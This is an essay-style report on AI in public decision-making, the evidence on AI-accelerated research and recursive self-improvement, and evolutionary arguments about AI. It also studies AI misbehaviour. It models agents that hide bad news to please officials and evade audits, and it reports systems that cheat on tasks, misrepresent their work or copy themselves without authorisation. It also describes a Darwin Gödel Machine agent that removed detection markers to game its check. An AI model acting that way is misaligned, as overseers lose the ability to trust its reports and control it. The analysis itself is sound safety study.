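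Danaher had already considered giving citizens their own AI assistants. He objected that citizens would depend on whoever built the assistants. He also drew a warning from chess, where top players teamed with a computer could be at a disadvantage because they overruled it too often. If deferring to the machine works better, an assistant may leave its user understanding less.

In chess, the result shows whether deference was wise, but a judge who accepts an AI summary of a 10,000-page record gets no such result. If the agency used the same model, the judge and the agency may both miss the same flaw. AI is probably best used here to point the judge to a page that her clerk can read. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 US adults from 29 July to 10 August, found that 46% expected AI to make complicated information easier to understand, but only 22% thought it would make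 it easier to know which information about the government is true.

### A tax change that harms one region

In an invented example, a country of 10 million people is considering a tax reform. An AI system forecasts that the reform will raise yearly income by €300 for each of 9.5 million people and lower it by €1,500 for each of the 500,000 people in the north. The winners would gain €2.85 billion a year and the losers would lose €0.75 billion, so total income would rise by €2.1 billion. Should the country adopt the reform?

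The forecasts are claims of fact. They may be wrong, especially about whether northerners will move away or find other work, but evidence bears on them. How much a northerner's loss should count is a different kind of question. Call the weight on each euro lost in the north *w*, with a euro gained elsewhere counting as 1. The reform is worthwhile if

2.85 > 0.75 × *w*, or *w* < 3.8.

An AI system can calculate the 3.8, but no amount of tax data can determine whether *w* should be 1 or 5. Someone who thinks a region shouldn't bear such a loss, no matter how much others gain, would reject the formula itself.

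Critics say that AI hides value choices behind apparent neutrality, and the example shows how. If the ministry asks for the reform that maximises total income, it has set the weight *w* to 1. The request sounds technical, and the system's report may not mention the weight, even if no one intends to deceive. A human economist can also make this choice without announcing it, but a single system used in hundreds of decisions would make it in all of them.

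Sætra would have the people set the values first. But a parliament that votes for "growth and regional fairness" hasn't decided how much weight to give each, and many members will find out what they think only when they see which towns lose. Either the system sets the weights or the question goes back to parliament. If it goes back often enough, politicians keep making many of the decisions Sætra wanted to delegate.

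The case fits Caputo's view better. Caputo separates value-laden trade-offs from technical questions and says that science can't dictate the answer to a trade-off. AI could show parliament the threshold of 3.8 and the assumptions behind it, and calculate the cost of compensating the north. Paying the full €0.75 billion would leave the other regions about €221 better off per person. Parliament would still have to decide whether to pay, and whether money makes up for a closed school.

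Danaher's objection still applies to the factual half of the decision. A northerner who sees *w* can argue that it is too low, but if nobody can explain the forecast of a €1,500 loss, she can't argue that the true loss is €4,000. A loss of that size would reverse the decision for anyone who sets *w* at 2.

### Would people accept it?

Surveys can test Sætra's second objection, which is a prediction about what people will regard as legitimate. But they can't test Danaher's claim about what a government has the right to do, because a majority might accept a system that treats the north unjustly.

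The Collective Intelligence Project, the research organisation behind *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, surveyed about 1,000 people in each of several international rounds between March and August 2025. It asked whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. Agnew, its research director, gives the share who agreed as 37%. In the ninth round, which surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries, 36.6% agreed. That is a large minority, but the round averaged only 16 people per country, too few to show much about opinion in any one country.

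In 2025, 58% of respondents trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so, according to Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025). These separate ratings don't show that 58% trust chatbots more than their representatives, although the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws that conclusion from them. If the same people answered both questions, the figures guarantee only that at least 30% trusted their chatbot without trusting officials.

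Trusting a chatbot is also very different from wanting it to govern. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, 28% of respondents agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. Agnew reports that 36.9% distrusted AI companies but only 15.5% distrusted chatbots, which is odd because the companies decide how the chatbots behave.

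Question wording affects other survey results too. CleanTechnica's *Study suggests people trust AI more that government and social media* (2026) reported in August on a survey that asked who would weigh people's interests more fairly in a decision affecting daily life. Almost 40% chose an AI system and about 31% chose a person, though not necessarily a politician. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April how much they trusted AI, without comparing it to anyone. In that poll, 32% trusted it at least a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, and 23% to make ethical ones. Many people may think poorly of AI's judgement but still prefer it to their government's.

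### Why unpersuaded officials delegate anyway

Delegation to AI can spread even if neither side wins this argument. Besides reasons to delegate, which concern whether the decisions will be better, there are pressures to delegate, which put those who refuse at a disadvantage however good or bad the decisions are.

In April 2026, the US General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing, announced plans to automate a million work hours a year, roughly equal to 500 full-time jobs. It had cut nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024, Asia Times reports. Caputo counts 3,611 reported uses of AI across the federal government, 445 of them "high-impact", in agencies that are losing experts and have orders to adopt the technology faster.

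Suppose budget cuts reduce an office from 50 caseworkers to 30, so it can handle only 600 claims a week instead of 1,000. The manager believes, correctly, that the available AI system makes more mistakes than the lost caseworkers did. But she can't bring them back, so she must either use the system or let 400 more families wait every week, and she may reasonably choose the system. Saving money can also be a good reason to delegate, if the savings pay for something more valuable than what the public loses. The manager never got to make that comparison, because someone else had already cut the budget.

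Rivalry between states works similarly. Two governments may both prefer to keep human review of sanctions or military plans. But if each suspects that the other will drop it and believes, even wrongly, that speed gives an advantage, both may drop it pre-emptively and end up with an arrangement neither wanted. The pressure is much weaker in areas such as bus subsidies, where no foreign power gains from a slow decision.

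Career concerns add to the pressure to adopt AI, as the UAE's assessment of its ministers shows, and so do concerns about reputation. Consultants also help make delay look irresponsible. The *2026 Digital Government Citizen Survey Report* (2026) from BCG, which sells consulting to governments, tells them that "standing still is no longer an option".

These pressures also threaten the safeguards that make the case for delegation credible. Sætra's backup arrangements require people who can do the work when the system fails, and his council needs members who can understand the system. Both cost money without saving any in an ordinary year. A ministry has reason to pay for them if it delegates because it thinks AI will decide better, but it will be tempted to cut them first if its aim is to close a budget gap.

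## How AI systems could improve themselves, and how far this has come

When a ministry hands a task to an AI system, it bases that decision on how the system works at the time. The system may later change, and what the ministry then has to check depends on which part changed.

### Four things that can change

An AI agent can modify itself without changing the weights of the model inside it. Suppose an agent that forecasts budgets notes that the transport ministry asks for 10% more than it needs every year, and reads the note before making its next forecast. Only its memory has changed. The agent could also revise its standing instructions, or give itself a new tool by writing a small program that catches pensions counted twice. An official can read the notes or the program.

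Changing a model's weights requires further training, for example on past forecasts that turned out to be accurate. Nobody can read the changed weights the way they can read a note. The largest change is to replace the model with a successor that an AI system helped to design and train. The successor may share no weights with the model it replaces.

Researchers often use the term "self-improvement" more strictly than governments or advertisers do. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) require two properties, autonomy and continuity. Autonomy means the process runs without people labelling data or correcting mistakes, though other programs, such as automatic graders, may take part. Continuity means each round builds on the results of the last. They divide the process into collecting data, selecting the useful part, updating the model's weights and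 refining its answers during use, with automatic evaluation throughout. They treat "self-evolving agents", which adapt through memory, tools and feedback from their surroundings, as a related but separate subject.

Much of what exists today covers only one of these stages. Yang and colleagues describe a project called FineWeb-Edu, in which researchers had a language model rate web pages for educational value and then trained a filter on the ratings. Filtering the training text this way raised scores on a standard knowledge test by 12%. One model helped choose what other models would learn from, but people set up the project, and nothing in it led automatically to a second round.

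### Improving the improver

Wiener's checkers program is a case of bounded improvement. It got better at checkers by adjusting how it weighed factors that people had given it, but it never got better at learning. Similarly, the budget agent's notes make its forecasts more accurate but don't make it better at taking notes.

Suppose an AI system finds a way to train models 10% faster. The next model arrives sooner and may find another saving. This is recursive, but it needn't lead to an explosion. If each gain is half as large as the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), training never gets more than about 21% faster, however many rounds there are. Good's intelligence explosion requires gains that don't shrink like this.

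AI self-improvement can take place across a whole company and does not require the self-rewriting program that people often picture. For example, version 5 of a model might write code, run experiments and produce training data that engineers use to train version 6. Version 5 never changes, and the company may delete it afterwards. The company's ability to build models improves, and people may still approve every step. In full recursive self-improvement, AI systems build their successors with no human involvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants legislation to include "speed limits" that would prevent this.

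### How improvements reach a ministry

A ministry's AI system can improve when its supplier releases a new version, or it can adapt on site by accumulating notes, instructions and tools as it works. The UAE prime minister's phrase "improves in real time" fits only the second, because a large training run for a new version can take three months or more.

The adaptation an agent does on site is usually limited, because a ministry's notes on bus subsidies don't help anyone build a better model. It is also easier to inspect than a new version of the model, if the ministry keeps a record of what the agent wrote and when. The supplier holds most of the evidence about what changed in a new version. If an agent has collected 4,000 notes under one version, the next version may respond to those notes differently, so testing it without them would miss part of its behaviour.

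Self-improving AI can therefore affect a government that doesn't build it. If a supplier runs the self-improvement loop, a ministry that uses its system receives the results with each release.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Better AI does more research, but each further advance may take more research to find. Whether such a loop accelerates depends on which effect is stronger. A simple model combines the two.

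Let S be software capability and R the total research effort that people and machines have ever put in. Assume that

S = R^r

where r, the returns to research effort, is the number of times S doubles when R doubles once. At r = 1.5, doubling all past research multiplies capability by about 2.8. At r = 0.8, it multiplies capability by about 1.7.

Next, assume that AI does all the research. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, effort per month doubles too, so new effort is proportional to S. The growth rate of S equals r times the growth rate of R, and R grows at a rate proportional to S/R, which compares this month's research with everything done before. Since R = S^(1/r), the growth rate of S varies as

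S^((r−1)/r)

The exponent is positive if r is above 1 and negative if r is below 1. The table shows the effect when the first doubling of S takes a year.

| r | What each doubling of S does to its growth rate | Length of the first four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Cuts it by about 16% | 12, 14.3, 17, 20.2 |
| 1 | Nothing | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.5 | Raises it by about 26% | 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6 |

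At r = 0.8, progress slows but capability keeps growing, so the loop can still produce a very capable system eventually. At r = 1.5, the doublings get so short that infinitely many would fit into less than five years. That is impossible, so r must fall at some point. Chan and colleagues accept this and say nobody knows how much progress is possible before physical and computational limits bring r below 1.

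Their own equation is slightly more general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality and E is the research workforce at a given moment. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up progress. In this version, r is λ/β. The simple model is the special case in which λ = 1, so twice the workforce makes progress twice as fast. Both versions have the same threshold, r = 1, but they can predict different speeds.

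Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill, who in 2025 used historical data to estimate r in three subfields of AI research, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 31%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of gains in training efficiency, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

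The simple model, with the same r and the same starting pace, gives 21% per doubling and takes about 23 months instead of 17. The difference comes from λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is surprising, because the same paper warns that extra researchers duplicate each other's work. Whether r is above 1 matters more than this difference, and the data don't settle it. The 90% intervals for r in the three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values below 1, at which the loop fades.

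The estimates could also be wrong in ways that these intervals don't capture. They come from years in which computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips, which would make r too high. They also mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting authors on published papers, which could push r either way. Economists have tested this kind of equation on fields that grew by a few percent a year, but here it has to describe growth many times faster.

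### What could hold it back

The value of r already reflects diminishing returns, but not the other frictions that Chan and colleagues list. Any of these could slow progress even if r is well above 1.

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion, but nobody has established whether experiments have to grow this way. Small experiments may reveal little about huge models, but researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments, and better methods could let them extrapolate further.

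The paper estimates that if AI systems matched expert researchers at today's running costs, OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million of them, or between 2 million and 200 million given the uncertainty. This is because OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and a day of a human researcher's work corresponds to roughly 500,000. The same friction would limit what these AI researchers could do, since they would have to wait for a limited number of chips to run their experiments, and the chips used to run the researchers themselves would be unavailable for experiments.

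**Data.** The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of AI development. In mathematics and coding, developers get around this by having a model make many attempts and learn from those that work. This method suits AI research because an agent can change a training program and quickly see whether it runs better. It is less suited to biology, where checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

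Political decisions are probably harder still, because no quick test shows whether a pension reform was wise. A supplier's models could therefore improve very fast at writing software but much more slowly at advising a minister, and their rising scores on coding tests would be weak evidence of the quality of their advice.

Even a few tasks that resist automation could greatly limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go at most five times as fast. At 95%, the limit would be twenty times. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which automation overcomes this problem if it advances fast enough in both software and hardware, but they say there are no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

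A training run that takes three months limits how often a new generation of models can appear, however clever the researchers are. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model after its main training, or by finding ways to reach the same level of performance with less training. No one knows how far either approach can go.

### How much of the research AI does

The simple model describes full automation, which no company has reached. By Anthropic's figures, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

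These are large changes, but AI's share of the work does not measure how much faster the work gets done. If AI took over the code that was easiest to write, 80% of the lines may have taken far less than 80% of the effort.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. OpenAI wrote the definition and made the measurements itself. Its next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

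AI systems' research abilities are uneven. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from tasks that took experts seconds in 2023. One automated pipeline generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. But GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model at the time, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can do, and AI systems still sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. Researchers who have to check everything for cheating lose some of the time the systems save.

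### Asking people how much faster they work

People's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are the easiest measure to collect, but they have been unreliable. In 2025 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers and 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reports these results.

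The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the 19% figure doesn't measure the effect of current AI. The gap between what people felt and what happened is still a reason for caution. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but by February 2026 it considered the result "likely a bad proxy" for the real effect (METR, 2026). Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others had trouble reporting how long a task took because they worked on something else while the agent was running.

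In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial. Also in May, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

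Counting output avoids relying on people's memory, but the count can mislead. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, calculates that if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done (Kwa, 2026). He stresses that coding is only part of the job and that some of his colleagues disagree with him. His estimate depends heavily on the assumption about quality, since a model that writes long-winded code would raise the count without helping researchers get more done.

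### What METR found at Anthropic

Measuring the models avoids both problems. If AI speeds up research, new models should improve faster than they used to. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data and to scores of unreleased models, and interviewed employees.

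Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, a ministry that re-examines its supplier's model once a year would face about as much change between examinations as it used to see in two years.

METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

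METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

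In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees who used the company's newest internal model reported a far larger effect, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, research may not speed up by as much, because a person who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

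Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports further limits. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier ones. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had no confidence in that conclusion.

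Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That reason is plausible, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it free use of their models, and its team disagreed about some findings, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports.

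### Does this contradict Anthropic's own figures?

Anthropic had given lower numbers only weeks before in its system cards, the documents in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card for its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7.

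The numbers are compatible, since "at least 1.5" allows for a doubling without implying one, and 1.7 lies well inside METR's interval. METR explained that its estimate was higher than the Haiku card's because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. These three models had finished training between July and October.

The figures can also measure different things. METR's 1.9 is the total acceleration from all causes. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Anthropic's pace of progress could therefore have nearly doubled without AI alone having doubled it.

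METR objected to how Anthropic had described the acceleration of its research in August. In its public risk report that month, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was an acceleration by a factor of just under 2. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but said that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. It said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

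The data are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but the difference matters if a company has promised to act at a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already.

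### Has the loop begun?

A single doubling in the pace of progress is compatible with any value of r. AI assistance could have given Anthropic one large boost, after which progress continues at the new speed or slows again. Evidence of a self-reinforcing loop would be a pace that keeps rising because each generation of models is better at building the next.

One-time boosts to AI progress have happened before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique like this can speed up progress even if AI didn't invent it. METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

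In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubted that a feedback loop caused the spring jump in Anthropic's scores. He suggested that Anthropic might have caught up after lagging behind, spent unusually heavily on training, or taught its models general skills that helped on many tests at once. METR's later findings count against heavier spending as the explanation for the year as a whole, but less against the other two explanations. A general gain in agents' skills could both raise the scores and speed up research.

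In *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (July 2026), Cunningham and colleagues set a stricter test, which is whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute stopped growing. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the evidence, the gains had not reached that point, though newer systems were probably getting close. METR's finding doesn't settle the matter, because it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause but did not show that progress would accelerate with no growth at all.

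To settle the question, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and only the companies have those figures. Outside tests are also becoming less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. A ministry can test only the models its supplier has released, and the three models that raised METR's estimate were still unreleased.

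## What evolution means for AI systems

METR could measure progress at Anthropic because people had already agreed on tests for it. Evolution can happen without such tests, and it favours whatever gets copied and kept, even if nobody would call the result better.

### Variation, inheritance and selection

A population evolves if its members differ (variation), if new members resemble the ones they came from (inheritance), and if some kinds leave more successors than others (selection). The budget systems that ministries copied and adjusted in the invented case meet all three conditions.

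Autonomous evolution is change in a population of AI systems through variation, inheritance and selection, without any person directing the overall process. Evolution is still autonomous even if every official thinks carefully about which system to copy, as long as nobody chose the combined result of those decisions. An engineer who writes 100 versions of an instruction, tests them and keeps the best one also uses variation and selection, but her process isn't autonomous because she chose the goal and can stop at any time.

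Self-improvement requires a measure of what counts as better. Suppose the measure is accuracy, and a forecasting system improves and therefore warns of more deficits. If officials get tired of the warnings and renew the contract for a less accurate rival instead, evolution favours the rival. The returns to research effort, r, affect how fast capability grows, but they don't determine which other traits spread with it.

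### Hendrycks's argument

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the best-known case that evolution could turn AI against people. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues from two premises:

1. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.
2. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, and that this would erode human control.

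For the first premise, Hendrycks argues that AI will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution. There will be many different agents, since armies and advertisers want different things. Each generation will resemble the last, even if developers train it from scratch, because they reuse data and designs. Users will adopt some agents more than others. Hendrycks therefore thinks evolution is assured and only its strength is in question. He expects it to be strong if agents are varied, adapt quickly and face intense competition.

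The three conditions are easy to meet, however. Hendrycks's own example is web browsers. Chrome spread and Internet Explorer died out, but people remained in charge of browsers. The first premise therefore depends mainly on his further claim that competition weakens safety measures. His evidence is that developers moved from programs like the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to systems that teach themselves and are much harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it is weaker evidence that they would give up obedience, which their customers also want.

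In the second premise, a "selfish" system is one that behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at others' expense, whether or not it intends anything. Hendrycks lists traits that could help an agent spread, such as merely appearing useful, being difficult to switch off, and gaining influence over its users. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes get better results.

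Evolution also produces cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that this would protect people. Animals may help others that can return the favour, but advanced AI systems might need nothing from humans. Animals also help their relatives, and AI systems would be more closely related to one another than to humans.

Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is so broad that his conclusion is less alarming than it sounds. He writes that an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, but the same would be true of a popular accounting program. Deception and resistance to being switched off are much more worrying, but they spread only if they make an agent more likely to be kept. In slides with the same title, Hendrycks (2024) nevertheless drops the "probably" and claims that advanced AIs "will be selfish".

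### Who does the selecting?

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development is more like selective breeding, where people decide which animals reproduce, than like evolution in the wild. In their view, evolution becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents with foresight direct it. Developers and customers can select for docility and obedience, so even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish systems. Boudry compares this to breeding friendly dogs in the summary of a talk, *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs?*

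The two philosophers agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems could gravely endanger human societies if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. The disagreement is therefore about how long people will control which systems get copied, and how well they will use that control.

Hendrycks's answer to the comparison with breeding is that competition limits which agents people can choose. A company that insists on the more cautious agent may lose its customers to one that doesn't, and then its preferences no longer affect which agents spread. He imagines a war in which leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their autonomous weapons but expect certain defeat without them. They may take the risk even though they would much prefer weapons they could control.

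This reply is most convincing where rivals can exploit caution. A transport ministry is under no pressure from foreign powers to buy an agent that flatters it, and a government is a large enough customer to demand a different one. But ministries choose from what suppliers sell. If suppliers compete mainly on speed and test scores, they may not offer a slower agent that reports its uncertainty.

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry gave a different reason to doubt the comparison with dogs. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They think even breeding could fail, because farmers selected animals for traits like milk or wool, which didn't help the animals escape, while AI developers select for intelligence, which might help AI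 systems do so. In a statement on the paper, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research said that such selection will make AI systems better at deceiving people and more likely to deceive them.

Greater intelligence fairly naturally makes a system better able to deceive, but it need not make the system more inclined to, because developers can select for honesty at the same time, as breeders selected large dogs that were also gentle. It is hard to know whether developers have succeeded. *Reply to Boudry* (2026), by the same three authors, points out that developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a failure occurs once in a million uses, for example, 1,000 tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing it.

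Boudry argues in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the danger is further off than Müller and colleagues suggest. Müller and colleagues reply that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have broken into computers to make unauthorised copies. They concede that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", though it could allow uncontrolled evolution to start. Copying provides inheritance, but evolution also requires the copies to differ in ways that affect how many further copies they make.

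They also argue that when society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. That rule is too strong to guide a government, since some expert fears catastrophe from almost any powerful technology. The international declaration they cite calls only for cost-effective measures.

### The Price equation

Hendrycks's paper contains almost no mathematics. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen said he would have found an actual model very useful, since evolutionary biology is full of them. A natural starting point is an equation that George Price published in 1970, which Hendrycks describes in words:

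w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the level of a trait in system i, and wᵢ is the number of successors the system leaves, which biologists call its fitness. Δzᵢ is the difference between system i's trait level and the average level among its successors. E is the average over all present systems, w̄ is their average fitness, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait level from one round to the next.

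The first term on the right, the covariance, represents selection and is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term represents change during transmission and is positive if successors tend to have more of the trait than the systems they came from, which can happen even when every system leaves the same number of successors.

The equation is true of any population that fits these definitions, including browsers and budget software, so it can't show that AI will become selfish. That would require evidence about which traits are associated with more copies.

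### Agents that please officials

In an invented example, a government runs 1,000 AI agents that report on its programmes. Half of them report bad news, and the other half leave it out to please officials. Every six months, departments decide which agents to renew or copy. They find the agents that leave out bad news more pleasant to work with and choose them 1.2 times as often, without intending to reward flattery.

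Let z be 1 for an agent that pleases and 0 for one that reports bad news. Their fitness is 1.2 and 1, so the average is 1.1 and the covariance is 0.05. The copies are exact, so the second term is zero. The share of pleasing agents therefore rises by 0.05/1.1, or about 4.5 percentage points, in the first round. After n rounds, the share is

1.2ⁿ / (1.2ⁿ + 1)

After ten rounds, or five years, the share of agents that flatter is 6.19/7.19, or about 86%. Nobody wanted this. The mix of agents changed even though no agent learned to flatter or changed its behavior in any other way.

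The government could stop this by having auditors compare the agents' reports with what happened and dropping any agent that hid bad news. If a pleasing agent has a one-in-four chance of being caught in each round, its fitness falls from 1.2 to 0.9.

| Rounds | Pleasing agents without audits | Pleasing agents with audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 47% |
| 5 | 71% | 37% |
| 10 | 86% | 26% |
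| 20 | 97% | 11% |

The pleasing kind declines if audits have more than a one in six chance of catching each pleasing agent per round, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. The government could also repair agents instead of dropping them, which would change the second term of the equation. If staff corrected one in twelve of the pleasing agents in each new round to report bad news, the pleasing share would stay at 50%.

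Such audits suit quarterly revenue forecasts much better than pension forecasts. They can also fail because, as Müller and colleagues argue, imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape that control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

A small change to the example shows how this could happen. Suppose five of the 500 pleasing agents leave out bad news only on subjects that the auditors never check. Their fitness stays at 1.2, while the other pleasing agents have a fitness of 0.9. After ten rounds, this group makes up only about 4% of all agents, and the audits seem to be working. After thirty rounds, or fifteen years, it makes up about 70%. Random audits that could cover any subject would remove this advantage.

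The example makes simplifying assumptions. The advantage stays at 1.2, although a department that missed a huge deficit because of a cheerful report would probably value such reports less afterward. The agents also don't affect their own copying. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI lineages (systems together with their descendants) whose reproduction depends on how humans respond to them. It concludes that the forces keeping AI aligned may weaken as people lose control over its replication. People should therefore establish good evaluation, and base their rewards on it, while they can still influence which systems reproduce.

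The assumption that AI programs are copied exactly may also stop holding. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) describes a system in which humans control which programs get computing resources, but the programs design their own descendants instead of changing through random mutation, as organisms do. A program could then succeed by doing well itself or by designing descendants that do well. A government that tests only the present generation would measure only the first ability.

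### Experiments with agents that change themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine is the clearest experiment with all three conditions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with one coding agent, built on a language model whose weights stayed fixed. Over 80 rounds, their program picked agents from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants, and had them rewrite their own code. It then tested the new agents on programming problems and added those that still worked to the archive.

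The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of bugs from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The agents had added better tools for editing files and a step that compared several possible solutions. Results were worse when the researchers switched off either the self-modification or the archive. Newer models far exceed these scores without rewriting themselves, so the result matters mainly as evidence that the method works.

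In a separate test, the researchers rewarded agents for not falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the checking program used to detect these claims. This resembles how agents avoid audits in the invented example, except that here the researchers could read the changed code and trace which agent it came from.

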